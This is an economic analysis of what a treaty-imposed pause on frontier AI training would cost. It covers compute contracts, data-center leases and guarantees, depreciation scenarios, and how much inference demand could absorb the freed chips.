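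*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the first total, and *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives the second. The $275 billion that Kahn adds to the cloud purchases matches the sum of two items in Forlini's article: up to $150 billion for the later capacity, and $125.2 billion in rent for data centers that partners will run for Anthropic. Forlini's total seems to leave out that rent.

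Reports of about $800 billion probably combine Kahn's cloud purchases with the leases that *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) describes as signed but not yet started. Together these come to $796 billion. The figures come from different dates, so the total could miss some contracts or count others twice.

The newest figure, $900.9 billion, is the best one for Anthropic's total compute obligations, but it is too broad for estimating losses from a pause. The contracts run until 2045, and only $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If Anthropic could use none of its rented compute for a year, it would lose roughly that much, or about 8% of the total.

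The scope of the pause also affects who would lose the money. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses their capacity, but pays only as they deliver it. In a training-only pause, the three companies could still deliver the capacity on time and charge for it. Anthropic, which spends about four times as much on computing for research as for serving customers, would have to find another use for much of that capacity. Under a compute cap, the three companies could not add the promised capacity, so Anthropic would not have to pay for it. They would lose the rent but save the cost of the chips. In either case, a court might still decide that the treaty had suspended the contracts.

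### One rent payment in several sets of accounts

Many companies can depend on the same rent, as at Meta's Hyperion campus. Meta sold 80% of the project to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion to build a campus of about 2 gigawatts. Meta agreed to rent it from 2029 to 2049 in five four-year terms, with the right to leave at each renewal. If Meta leaves and the campus sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference.

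Meta owes the rent to the joint venture, and the bondholders rely on it for repayment. Suppose that a similar campus is worth $30 billion and carries $24 billion of debt, and that the tenant guarantees a minimum value of $26 billion. If the tenant leaves and the campus sells for $22 billion, the tenant pays the $4 billion difference under the guarantee. The owners receive $26 billion in all, repay the lenders in full, and are left with $2 billion instead of $6 billion.

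The total loss is $8 billion, split equally between tenant and owners. But if the owners claimed the full fall in the campus's value, the lenders claimed the same fall in their collateral, and the tenant claimed its payment, the claims would come to $20 billion. (These numbers are invented. Hyperion itself would lose little in a one-year pause in 2027, as long as construction could continue, because its rent does not start until 2029.)

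Company balance sheets would not show all of these overlaps. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft explains that Meta did not have to record either the future rent or the guarantee as a liability, although one of the two will certainly cost it money. The draft also cites a Moody's estimate that hyperscalers had about $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. A fund would have to ask claimants for the contracts.

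The chips can also serve as collateral. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a company that rents out computing power built for AI), borrowed $2.3 billion against Nvidia chips in 2023 and $8.5 billion in March 2026, according to *The Fab visualizations*. A pause could leave such a borrower with valuable chips but too little cash to make its payments. It might need only a loan until the pause ended, which would cost a fund much less than compensation.

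### Nvidia's guarantees

Neoclouds often have weaker credit than hyperscalers, so landlords and lenders want a financially stronger company to back them. Nvidia has done so because it will sell chips to the data centers. By July 2026 it had disclosed up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments to support new data centers, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Nvidia promises to pay some landlords if their tenants default, and to buy computing capacity from some of the data centers. It has also agreed to back Firmus, an Australian neocloud, in buying about $15 billion of server racks.

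Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts that the risk was limited because Nvidia could move its chips to other customers and the commitments would not all come due at once. Both points are reasonable in an ordinary downturn and would hold fairly well under a compute cap, where customers would compete for existing chips. But during a production halt, some neoclouds would be paying rent on buildings that had received no chips. Nvidia would have no chips to move, several tenants could default within the same few months, and Nvidia's own sales would have stopped.

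Even then, adding $164.5 billion to the total loss would overstate it. If a tenant defaults on $1 billion of rent, for example, and Nvidia pays the landlord and then finds another tenant at $700 million, Nvidia loses $300 million and the landlord loses nothing. A fund could accept Nvidia's claim for the $300 million or the landlord's claim for an unpaid guarantee, but not both.

### A half-depreciated campus under each scope

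Suppose a 1-gigawatt campus is three years old. Its owner has written off half of the $28 billion of equipment and a tenth of the $13 billion of buildings and power infrastructure, leaving a book value of about $26 billion.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt site earns nearly $200 million a month, which would be about $24 billion a year for a gigawatt. Rents fall as chips age, so the example assumes that this campus would earn $12 billion in the pause year, half of it from training. It uses two cases for inference demand, both invented for illustration:

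- With strong demand, new customers take over the training capacity within a month. They pay the old rent in a training-only pause. Under the wider scopes, a shortage of chips raises all rents by 20%.
- With weak demand, customers pay only half the old rent for the training capacity in a training-only pause. Under the wider scopes they pay three quarters of it, because fewer new chips are competing for their business.

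Under a production halt, 5% of the chips also fail during the year and the owner can't replace them.

| Scope | Strong demand | Weak demand |
|---|---|---|
| Training-only pause | Loses $0.5 billion | Loses $3 billion |
| Pause with a compute cap | Gains $1.8 billion | Loses $1.5 billion |
| Pause with a production halt | Gains $1.5 billion | Loses $1.8 billion |

The worst result is a loss of about 12% of the campus's $26 billion book value, so a claim for the full book value would be more than eight times the loss.

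The narrowest scope would hurt this owner the most, although it would hurt Nvidia the least. New chips would keep arriving while training customers disappeared, so the existing chips would face more competition. The loss could be larger than the table shows, because cheap training capacity might also pull down rents in the other half of the campus. If those rents also fell by half, the owner would lose another $3 billion, but its customers would save the same amount. A claim for losses from a general fall in prices would also be as weak as a memory maker's.

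The MIRI draft would require owners to switch off hardware that inspectors can't verify, which could cause a much larger loss. If this campus stayed off all year, its owner would lose $12 billion in rent and save perhaps $1 billion on electricity, a net loss of about $11 billion. How quickly inspectors can approve a data center may matter more to owners of finished sites than the ban on training.

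### What a late opening costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay would cost a new 100-megawatt site in the United States $543 million over its life, or about 5.5% of the site's total value. Their model covers twelve years of operation plus the site's value afterward. At the same rate, a 1-gigawatt campus would lose about $5.4 billion.

The loss from opening a year late is less than a quarter of the $24 billion the campus would have earned in that year, because the campus still gets its full working life and the owner can put off buying the chips. If the campus had opened on time and then stood idle for a year, it would have lost most of the $24 billion while its chips went out of date. A treaty that has to keep some computing capacity out of use can therefore do so far more cheaply before the chips arrive.

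A one-year pause could delay some sites by less than a year and others by more. If a site's chips were due two months before a compute cap ended, the cap would delay the site by only two months. After a production halt, a site at the back of the queue for chips might wait much longer than a year. The Carnegie model puts the cost of delaying a 100-megawatt site at $178 million for three months and $877 million for eighteen months.

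The model is an imperfect guide to a global pause because it describes one site opening late while the others open on time. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a delay can also make a developer fall behind in the AI race, because it has less capacity for training better models. In a global pause, its rivals would lose the same time. If every new site opened late, computing capacity would also be scarcer, and each site could probably charge more when it did open, which would reduce the loss. Debt would increase the loss, because the model assumes that the owner pays from its own cash, whereas a borrower would owe interest throughout the delay.

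If a pause delayed all 36 gigawatts under construction in the United States by a full year, the loss would be about $195 billion at the Carnegie rate. This is an upper limit for the American sites rather than a likely figure, because some of them are not for AI and many would open only a few months late. Delays at sites in other countries would add to the loss. If the pause covered only training, construction could continue and most of this loss would not occur.

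### Losses expected without a pause

Some of these sites would have opened late even without a pause. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its 2026 capex plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Local opposition is also growing. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November 2026, and cites an estimate that half of the proposed additions in the United States could face stricter local scrutiny.

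A fund should subtract these delays. If a 100-megawatt site was already going to open six months late and a pause makes it a year late in total, the owner's loss rises from $353 million to $543 million by the Carnegie figures, so the pause added only $190 million. But opposition mostly threatens sites that nobody has started to build, where owners have spent little and would have small claims anyway. It is less of a reason to reduce claims for sites that have permits and are partly built.

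A payer could base a bigger argument on a forecast by the research firm Gartner (2026). It warns that if companies keep investing at today's rate, over $3.5 trillion of their spending on AI infrastructure could be at risk of impairment by the end of 2030. An asset is impaired when it can no longer earn back the value recorded in its owner's accounts, and the owner then has to write it down.

Gartner expects companies to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion from 2027 to 2030. To cover the spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return, data-center owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030. Gartner forecasts no more than $3.6 trillion of business and consumer revenue (Dina, 2026, *Gartner warns $3.5tn of AI infrastructure spending is at write-down risk*). The $3.5 trillion is an amount at risk, not a predicted loss, because some of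 the revenue shortfall would only mean earning less than 12%, and companies could respond by building less.

The Carnegie model is much more optimistic. A 100-megawatt site that earns $2.4 billion a year would recover Van Nieuwerburgh's construction cost of $4.1 billion in under two years, before running costs. If Gartner is right, the typical site will do much worse over the next few years, and the Carnegie model overestimates what a delay would cost that site.

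In the example above, the choice of forecast would matter most for the campus that had to shut down. Gartner forecasts only 42% of the revenue it says owners need. If the campus would have earned only that share of its expected rent, its loss would fall from $11 billion to about $4 billion. But that reduction would be too large for a pause in 2027. Many tenants have signed contracts, and developers pay part of their rent with investors' money, so a data-center owner can collect full rent for several years before weak sales to final customers reduce its income.

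A payer also cannot subtract the $3.5 trillion from the value of today's data centers, because companies have not yet built most of what Gartner describes. A pause could even prevent losses on those future projects. Gartner's forecast works out to about $1.5 trillion of spending a year from 2027, roughly half of it at risk. If a year without new chips led companies to drop their worst plans, they could save hundreds of billions of dollars. MacCarthy and Klaus quote the analyst Paul Kedrosky, who similarly thinks local opposition might save AI companies "from themselves".

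Companies might wait and then carry out the same plans. Investors had already become more doubtful about neoclouds before the wider market fell in November 2026, and a fund should account for those doubts when it values the neoclouds' assets.

### Whether a pause could make old chips more valuable

If chips lose value mainly because better ones arrive, a production halt should slow their depreciation. Suppose rents at the three-year-old campus would have kept falling at the same rate without a halt, from $12 billion in the pause year to $9.5 billion and then $7.6 billion over the next two years. If the halt postpones that decline by a year, the owner earns $12 billion and $9.5 billion in those two years instead. The gain is worth about $3.9 billion today at a 10% discount rate, more than the campus loses in any row of the table.

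Van Nieuwerburgh expects a similar effect from ordinary supply problems. A shortage of hardware could raise the value of existing facilities by limiting competition, while lenders to unfinished projects might not get their money back.

The $3.9 billion estimate is probably too high. Chip designers could keep working during a halt unless the treaty also restricted their research, so the first chips released afterward might be a bigger improvement than usual. Old chips would then quickly lose the value they had kept during the halt. Under a compute cap, some new chips would still enter the market as replacements. A training-only pause would not slow the arrival of new chips, although old chips might stay useful a little longer if nobody released larger models that needed newer hardware.

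Still, the gain matters because the same hyperscalers own both finished and unfinished sites. If demand were strong during a production halt, a finished campus would gain $1.5 billion during the year and up to $3.9 billion afterward. An unfinished campus of the same size that opened a year late would lose $5.4 billion. A company with one of each would come out about even, but it could still claim the $5.4 billion if the fund assessed each site separately.

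## How much demand for running existing models would make up

The estimated losses at the half-depreciated campus depend mainly on two guesses: that training brings in half of its rent, and that inference customers would pay between half and all of the old rent for the capacity freed by the pause. Records of how AI companies use their chips can make the first guess much more precise. The second depends on how much more AI people would buy if it got cheaper, and there is much less evidence on that.

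### Who uses the world's AI chips

The companies that build the most capable models probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reached that conclusion in May for the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave an estimate in September for each of five leading developers. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, which count each chip by its speed relative to Nvidia's H100.

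| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together the five used about 6.1 million. Chipmakers had sold roughly 20 million by then, but a chip does no work until somebody installs it. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five developers' share was 38%. If it takes six months, 12 million were running and the share was 51%. (These shares, like the other sums below that combine several sources, are calculations and not published estimates.)

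The ranges are wide because only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity year by year. It reported 1.9 gigawatts for the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts into chips by assuming that OpenAI's purchases match Nvidia's mix of sales. A second method, based on OpenAI's cloud spending and typical rental prices, gives 1.64 million, close to the first estimate. The estimate for Anthropic could be biased because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI described its rival's capacity to investors. The estimate for Google DeepMind relies mainly on a remark by Google's finance chief that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business.

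Most of the other chips do work that a frontier training pause would not affect. They select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Google users, run open models for smaller companies, and generate images and video.

### Paying customers, research and final training runs

Even at the five developers, only part of the computing goes to research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects estimates that put research at about three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. Gan also calculates from Anthropic's stock-market filing that serving paying customers accounted for at most 38% of the company's compute spending in 2025 and 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, free users and Anthropic's own use of its models.

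Press figures from the same filing seem inconsistent. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026 and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research, which would put the customers' share at 20%. But Forlini gives a total compute bill of $5.6 billion for the second quarter, and Epoch AI cites reports of about $3 billion for the first. The $2.4 billion is 28% of the resulting total of roughly $8.6 billion, close to Gan's figure. Kahn's research figure exceeds that total, so it probably includes costs other than compute. Anthropic's compute spending on everything else is therefore closer to three times its spending on paying customers than to four.

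Serving customers took up a smaller share of Anthropic's compute spending even as sales boomed. First-half revenue was 14 times that of a year earlier, while the cost of serving customers was 2.35 times as high and total compute spending was roughly four times as high. A developer can therefore sell much more AI and still use a growing share of its chips for research.

Differences in accounting explain part of the gap between the two companies. Microsoft has run OpenAI's models on its own chips for its own customers, and OpenAI's figures probably leave that capacity out. That capacity could be up to 25% as large as OpenAI's own fleet, and including that much would lower OpenAI's research share from 50% to 40%. Anthropic pays for the equivalent capacity itself. Gan's calculation also groups the computing used by Anthropic's free users with research, whereas OpenAI's inference half includes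 the computing used by ChatGPT's free users.

Research compute spending covers much more than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs for released models took 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, training data generated by other models, and models that were never released.

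Denain and Wu took the two Chinese totals from stock-market filings. They estimated the cost of each final run from the number of operations it needed, a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the fraction of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Any of these estimates could be quite wrong. MiniMax's share falls to 12.2% without its video models, with a 90% range of 6.4% to 23.5%. The percentages are also shares of spending. Final runs account for a larger share of the arithmetic, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

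### How much computing a pause would free

A ban on large training runs directly stops only the final runs and the biggest experiments. How much other research stops depends on the treaty and on developers' choices. The approval rule in the MIRI draft, for example, would delay many mid-sized experiments. A developer with no model to train might also choose to do less research. But one that expects to resume in twelve months has good reason to keep experimenting to improve its next model.

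| What stops | Share of the world's AI computing it frees |
|---|---|
| Final training runs only | 2–4% |
| All research, at OpenAI's 2025 share | 19% |
| Everything except paying customers, at Anthropic's 2026 share | 28% |

The table applies each share to all five developers and assumes they use 38% of the chips in operation. The first row also assumes half of their computing goes to research. The last row is too high, because developers would not cut off their free users, but it gives an upper limit.

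If a pause stops only the final training runs, it frees very little capacity for inference to fill. Governments worried about new algorithms as well as new models would want to stop more of the research, which would free five to ten times as much capacity. The campus that earns half its rent from training is a fair example of a site leased to a frontier developer that gives up all research, but it is far too pessimistic for the average data center.

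### Gan's two cases

Gan's model follows a developer that divides its computing among research on better models, research on safety, and customers. The three shares add up to 100%, and they start at 50%, 5% and 45%. At some point the developer finishes its frontier research, and the model then has to assume something about the 50% that this frees. Gan uses two cases:

- Under full redeployment, customers can use all of the freed computing at once, and their share jumps from 45% to 95%.
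- Under no redeployment, they can't use any of it, and their share stays at 45%.

Gan built the model to work out who should give up computing for extra safety research, and the answer depends largely on whether freed chips can serve customers. If they can, any delay in finishing the research postpones a large expansion of service, so taking the chips from customers now loses less value. If they can't, delay loses little, and some of the computing should come from research too. The answer changes when customers can use 63.5% of all computing after the research ends. That threshold ranges from below 40% to well over 100% as Gan varies how much customers value extra service.

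A pause would be like the end of research in Gan's model, except that customers would get more of the AI models they already use, rather than a finished AI model with ten times the service quality per unit of computing. Gan's shares of computing are still a useful guide to a pause, but the estimates of the benefit to customers are not.

If total computing doubles every six months, as in Gan's model of two rival countries, customers who keep a fixed 45% of it get four times as much after a year even without redeployment. Switching all training computing to running existing models would immediately give them the equivalent of about six and a half months of growth. In a pause that stops only training, data-center owners would have to find buyers for both the new chips and those freed from training.

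Gan also tries a slower version, in which customers take 6 to 24 months to expand into the freed computing. If they expand at a steady pace, the average share of freed capacity left unused during a one-year pause is a quarter for a 6-month expansion, half for 12 months, and three quarters for 24 months. If research everywhere has the same share of computing as at OpenAI, all of it stops, and customers take 12 months to expand, about 10% of the world's AI computing would sit idle on average over the year, a substantial loss but far less than a whole industry's capacity.

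### From training to serving

Gan quotes Anthropic's filing in support of both cases. Anthropic describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" that it allocates among research, customers and internal use. But it warns that it may be left with leased or dedicated infrastructure that poorly suits its needs if they change.

Neither statement is strong evidence. Companies list many risks in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic expects the problem. And a company that moves some of its chips between uses from week to week might still have trouble moving half of them at once.

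Two other facts make redeployment more plausible. Anthropic spent years building software that assigns work to Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips across several cloud companies, according to Forlini. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, by the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, reports that OpenAI moved computing from research to customers in March 2025, when a craze for AI-generated pictures brought ChatGPT 100 million sign-ups in a week. Those customers were already waiting, though, while in a pause developers would have to find customers after the chips became available.

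Clusters built for training can also run existing models. A large training run links many thousands of chips through a very fast network so they can work on one model together. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so an operator can divide the cluster into many groups and run a copy on each. This doesn't require such an expensive network, but having one does no harm.

Some research computing is already inference. Developers run existing models to generate training data. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the successful ones, and producing those attempts is also inference. The chips used for this work could switch to serving customers on the first day of a pause.

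The practical limits are mostly these:

- *Memory.* Serving a large model to many people takes a lot of fast memory, both for the model and for the conversations in progress. Older accelerators can be slow or expensive at this even when they are good enough for experiments.
- *Reliability.* A training run that loses power can restart from its last saved copy, so a training site may have less backup equipment than paying customers expect.
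- *Uneven demand.* Training can keep chips busy all night. If customers' use at night falls to half the daytime peak, and the two periods are equally long, a site with enough chips for the peak is only 75% busy on average. Jobs that can wait until night would fill some of the gap.
- *Customers.* A developer with many chips and few users has to rent its chips to somebody else.

Renting out a training site has a recent precedent. SpaceX's AI company built the Colossus data centers in Memphis to train its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. The deal shows that a developer can rent out a training site quickly, but Anthropic may be using the chips for research, so the deal isn't evidence that inference customers would use all of a site's capacity. In a pause, several developers would also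 be looking for tenants at the same time.

Full redeployment seems closer to the truth than none, as long as customers want the capacity. A delay of a few months is more plausible than an overnight switch or a year of idle chips.

### What extra capacity does to prices

Developers that suddenly have twice as much capacity to sell would probably have to lower their prices. How much this hurts them depends on the price elasticity of demand, e, which is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If capacity for customers grows by a factor g and all of it finds buyers, the price changes by a factor of g^(−1/e). Revenue is price times quantity, so

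**New revenue ÷ old revenue = g × g^(−1/e) = g^(1 − 1/e)**

In Gan's full redeployment, g is 95 ÷ 45, or about 2.11.

| Elasticity | Change in price | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −78% | −53% |
| 0.8 | −61% | −17% |
| 1.1 | −49% | +7% |
| 2 | −31% | +45% |

When the elasticity is exactly 1, lower prices cancel out higher sales and the industry's revenue stays the same. Below 1, revenue falls as sales rise. Gan's main case values customer services by the square root of their quantity, which corresponds to an elasticity of 2, a fairly optimistic assumption about revenue.

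The best direct estimate is much lower. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of AI models. Sellers charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. Several companies often sell the same open model at different prices, so they could compare how many tokens each company sold from day to day as prices changed, without differences in model quality affecting the result. They found elasticities of 1.08 and 1.11, depending on the statistical controls. The second figure has a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 1.5, which under full redeployment means anything from a 30% fall in revenue to a 30% rise.

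Even that may be too favorable. A seller that cuts its price on OpenRouter wins customers from other sellers of the same model. In a pause, every developer would have spare capacity, and they could not all win customers from each other. Demirer and colleagues say the elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller than the one they measured, which probably puts it below 1. OpenRouter's software also sends some requests to cheaper sellers automatically, so part of the measured response did not come from customers' decisions.

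However, the estimates capture how buyers react within days. A company that learns in January that AI has become much cheaper might need until summer to build a product around it. Demirer and colleagues point out that use has grown enormously as prices have fallen over the years, and accept that the long-run response could be larger. For a one-year pause, the relevant elasticity is between the short-run and long-run figures. A value of about 1 is a reasonable middle assumption, and it implies that revenue stays about flat as prices fall.

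Data from November 2026 offer a rough check. Paid token use rose 79% in a month while the average price fell 39%, and total spending rose 8%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). If lower prices caused all of the extra use, the price elasticity was about 1.2. The true response to price was probably weaker, because use was already growing quickly and the average price also falls when customers switch to cheaper models.

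### Developers' margins and data-center rents

A fall in token prices would affect developers before data-center owners. Anthropic earned $16.28 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers, or about $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. If token prices halved, it would still earn about $3.40 for each dollar. A developer with that margin would keep renting chips to serve customers, so chip rents would not have to fall as far as token prices. Sellers of open models could absorb much less of a fall in prices, because dozens of them compete to offer the same product.

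Revenue from customers might still not cover the cost of all the chips that research had used. Suppose Anthropic raised the share of its chips serving customers from 27% to 95%, and every other developer expanded in the same proportion. At an elasticity of 1.1, Anthropic's half-year revenue would rise by about $2 billion, while renting the reassigned chips would cost about $6 billion. It would need an elasticity of about 1.3 to break even. But those chips had been earning nothing from customers, so Anthropic's cash flow in the pause year would improve. Its loss would be the future profit from the better models it could not develop.

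As with cheaper memory, customers would save much of the money that developers failed to earn, so a fund should not count all of it as a loss.

Sources disagree about chip rents. Epoch AI found in May that AI chip rents had risen by about 30% since the start of the year. By mid-October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions and $3.53 in advertised offers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Both figures are well above the rent of under $1 that Research Affiliates gave for early 2026. Some of that difference must come from how each source measures rents, but the higher figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that four-year-old chips are nearly worthless.

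Demand looked less certain by late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Yet EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows rental prices for two of Nvidia's newer chips moving in opposite directions in the same week, and prices for older chips rising. If a pause began while servers were going unsold, the weak-demand case for the campus would be a better guide than the strong-demand case.

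### Customers who are already waiting

The revenue formula assumes that customers can buy as much as they want at today's price. If developers are turning customers away or limiting their use, they can sell the first part of any new capacity without cutting prices.

Suppose that at the current price, customers would buy 30% more than developers can supply. Under full redeployment, developers could then expand supply by 30% at that price, and only capacity beyond that would lower it. With an elasticity of 1.1, revenue would rise by 36%, compared with 7% if there were no unmet demand. With an elasticity of 0.8, it would rise by 15% instead of falling by 17%. Whether there is unmet demand could therefore matter more than the exact elasticity.

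There was strong evidence of such rationing earlier in 2026. Gan cites Anthropic's statement that demand for its computing has historically exceeded its supply. Parekh describes how the shortage held back Anthropic's growth before it rented Colossus. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that even record investment was not buying enough computing to meet demand. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated in June that the number of tokens the world could supply was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold.

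If those trends continued through a pause, demand would catch up with the freed capacity fairly soon. In a training-only pause, where supply keeps growing, it would take about seven to ten months. Under a compute cap that stopped supply from growing, it would take about four. (Better software would still let the same chips produce more tokens, so the real figure would be somewhat longer.)

But demand would probably grow more slowly than tenfold, because some of that growth came from new models. If it grew only fourfold, customers would still want all the freed capacity within about six and a half months under a compute cap. In a training-only pause, supply might grow as fast as demand, in which case the extra capacity would keep prices down all year.

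### A year without better models

Some customers spend more on AI because they expect it to keep improving, so a pause might reduce their spending. Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 is weak evidence that total spending would fall. Its revenue grew by 45% in three months, much more slowly than before, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown largely to models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. But Anthropic's customers could switch to a better rival, and in a pause no rival would be releasing better models.

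Past model releases are more informative. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that customers adopt a new model quickly and that its use settles within weeks. Some releases bring in new use, while others mostly replace an existing model. In the later study, new versions of Anthropic's Sonnet mainly took customers from older versions, so stopping releases like these would cost the industry little. Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 grew without immediately taking many customers from other models, so a pause that prevented such releases would deprive the industry of some new customers.

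A training pause might not prevent all successful new model releases. Grok Code Fast 1 and Gemini Flash 2.0 succeeded without being the most capable models on the market, and developers could still release small, cheap models if the treaty's limit on training runs was high enough.

Most customers also don't use the best model available. Demirer and colleagues ranked tokens by the test scores of the models that produced them. In December 2025, the token at the 90th percentile came from a model that scored about 0.6, while the best model scored over 0.7. Programmers wanted capable models, but people who needed translations mostly chose weaker, cheaper ones. Use therefore has plenty of room to grow within what existing models can do.

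Agents are the main reason to expect that growth. They carry out long tasks by calling a model repeatedly, and Gartner estimates that they need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as an ordinary chatbot, according to Research & Development World. If customers handed 4% of their chatbot tasks to agents that use 30 times as many tokens, total use would more than double, enough to fill the capacity in Gan's example. If the agents used only 5 times as many, customers would have to hand over 28% of their tasks to fill it. This assumes that agents' work is valuable enough for customers to pay for the extra tokens.

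Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. But these researchers are unusual users because they have cheap access and a pause might partly suspend their work.

Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that companies were having second thoughts about their AI spending and trying cheaper models. About 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from business customers who pay for what they use, and Kahn reports that many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, less than it earned in that quarter. Total spending on AI models still grew in November, but the monthly growth rate had fallen from 40% to 8%.

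Use of existing models would probably keep growing during a one-year pause, but more slowly than in 2026. Businesses have not yet adopted everything today's models can do, and a year is too short for them to run out of uses. Revenue is less certain, because developers with spare capacity and no better model to sell would have to compete mainly on price.

### Research costs that developers would save

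Developers would also stop paying for some research. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of close to $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. If 73% of that did not go to serving paying customers, as in the first half of the year, about $29 billion a year went to other uses, mainly research. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and about $25 billion of that would go to research if the split were the same as in 2025.

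The two companies together therefore spend roughly $54 billion a year on research computing. If a pause stopped only final training runs, it would affect $5 billion to $12 billion of this. The other three developers together had slightly more computing power than these two at the end of 2025, but Google and Meta mostly use their own chips, which cost them less than renting. Epoch AI finds that compute spending rises about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold at OpenAI, so all these figures would be higher for 2027.

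Much of the money developers saved by renting fewer chips would be lost by data-center owners. In an invented example, a developer rents chips for $10 billion to do research that would have been worth $12 billion in future profits. A pause stops the research, and the owner rents the same chips to inference customers for $7 billion. The developer loses $12 billion of future profit but saves $10 billion of rent, so it loses $2 billion overall. The owner loses $3 billion. The total loss is $5 billion, the difference between what the chips would have produced in research and what they earn from inference. A fund that paid the owner $3 billion and the developer $12 billion, ignoring the rent the developer saved, would pay three times the loss.

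If the developer has promised to pay for computing capacity whether or not it uses it, as Anthropic has in many of its contracts, it saves nothing by stopping training. It can resell the capacity for $7 billion, so it bears the whole $5 billion loss and the capacity's owner loses nothing.

Leaving the chips idle would save little beyond electricity, and staff costs would mostly continue. OpenAI's research and development cost $19 billion in 2025, of which only about $8 billion was for computing.

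Because the pause has a known end date, the two companies would also delay much of their spending rather than avoid it. If they postponed all $54 billion of research computing by one year, they would save about $5 billion at a 10% discount rate, or somewhat more if computing gets cheaper in the meantime. A fund that deducted the full $54 billion from their claims would overstate the saving, just as it would overstate Nvidia's loss if it treated every postponed chip order as permanently lost.

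Developers would still find it hard to prove a large claim. Anthropic keeps chips for research while customers are asking for more capacity, so Gan infers from the company's filing that it values a chip used for research above the revenue that chip would earn from customers. The difference is a real loss, but it consists of expected profits from models that nobody has trained. Neither full reparation nor the Montreal Protocol's rules would be likely to cover those profits.

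## What past sudden stops and market falls show

Any estimate of the losses from a pause depends on guesses about how much inventory would become worthless, how many orders would come back, and how easily owners could find other uses for their chips. No industry has been through a global training pause, but technology companies have lost large markets at short notice before, and their accounts help check those guesses.

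### The ban on Nvidia's H20

Nvidia designed the H20 accelerator for China, making it slow enough to satisfy earlier US export rules. On April 9, 2025, the US government told the company that it now needed a license to sell the chip there. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, and it then took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for parts it had promised to buy (Nvidia 2025). TipRanks quotes the company as saying that it could not ship another $2.5 billion of H20s that quarter, and that the charge cut its gross margin from 71.3% to 61.0%. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia expected to lose a further $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

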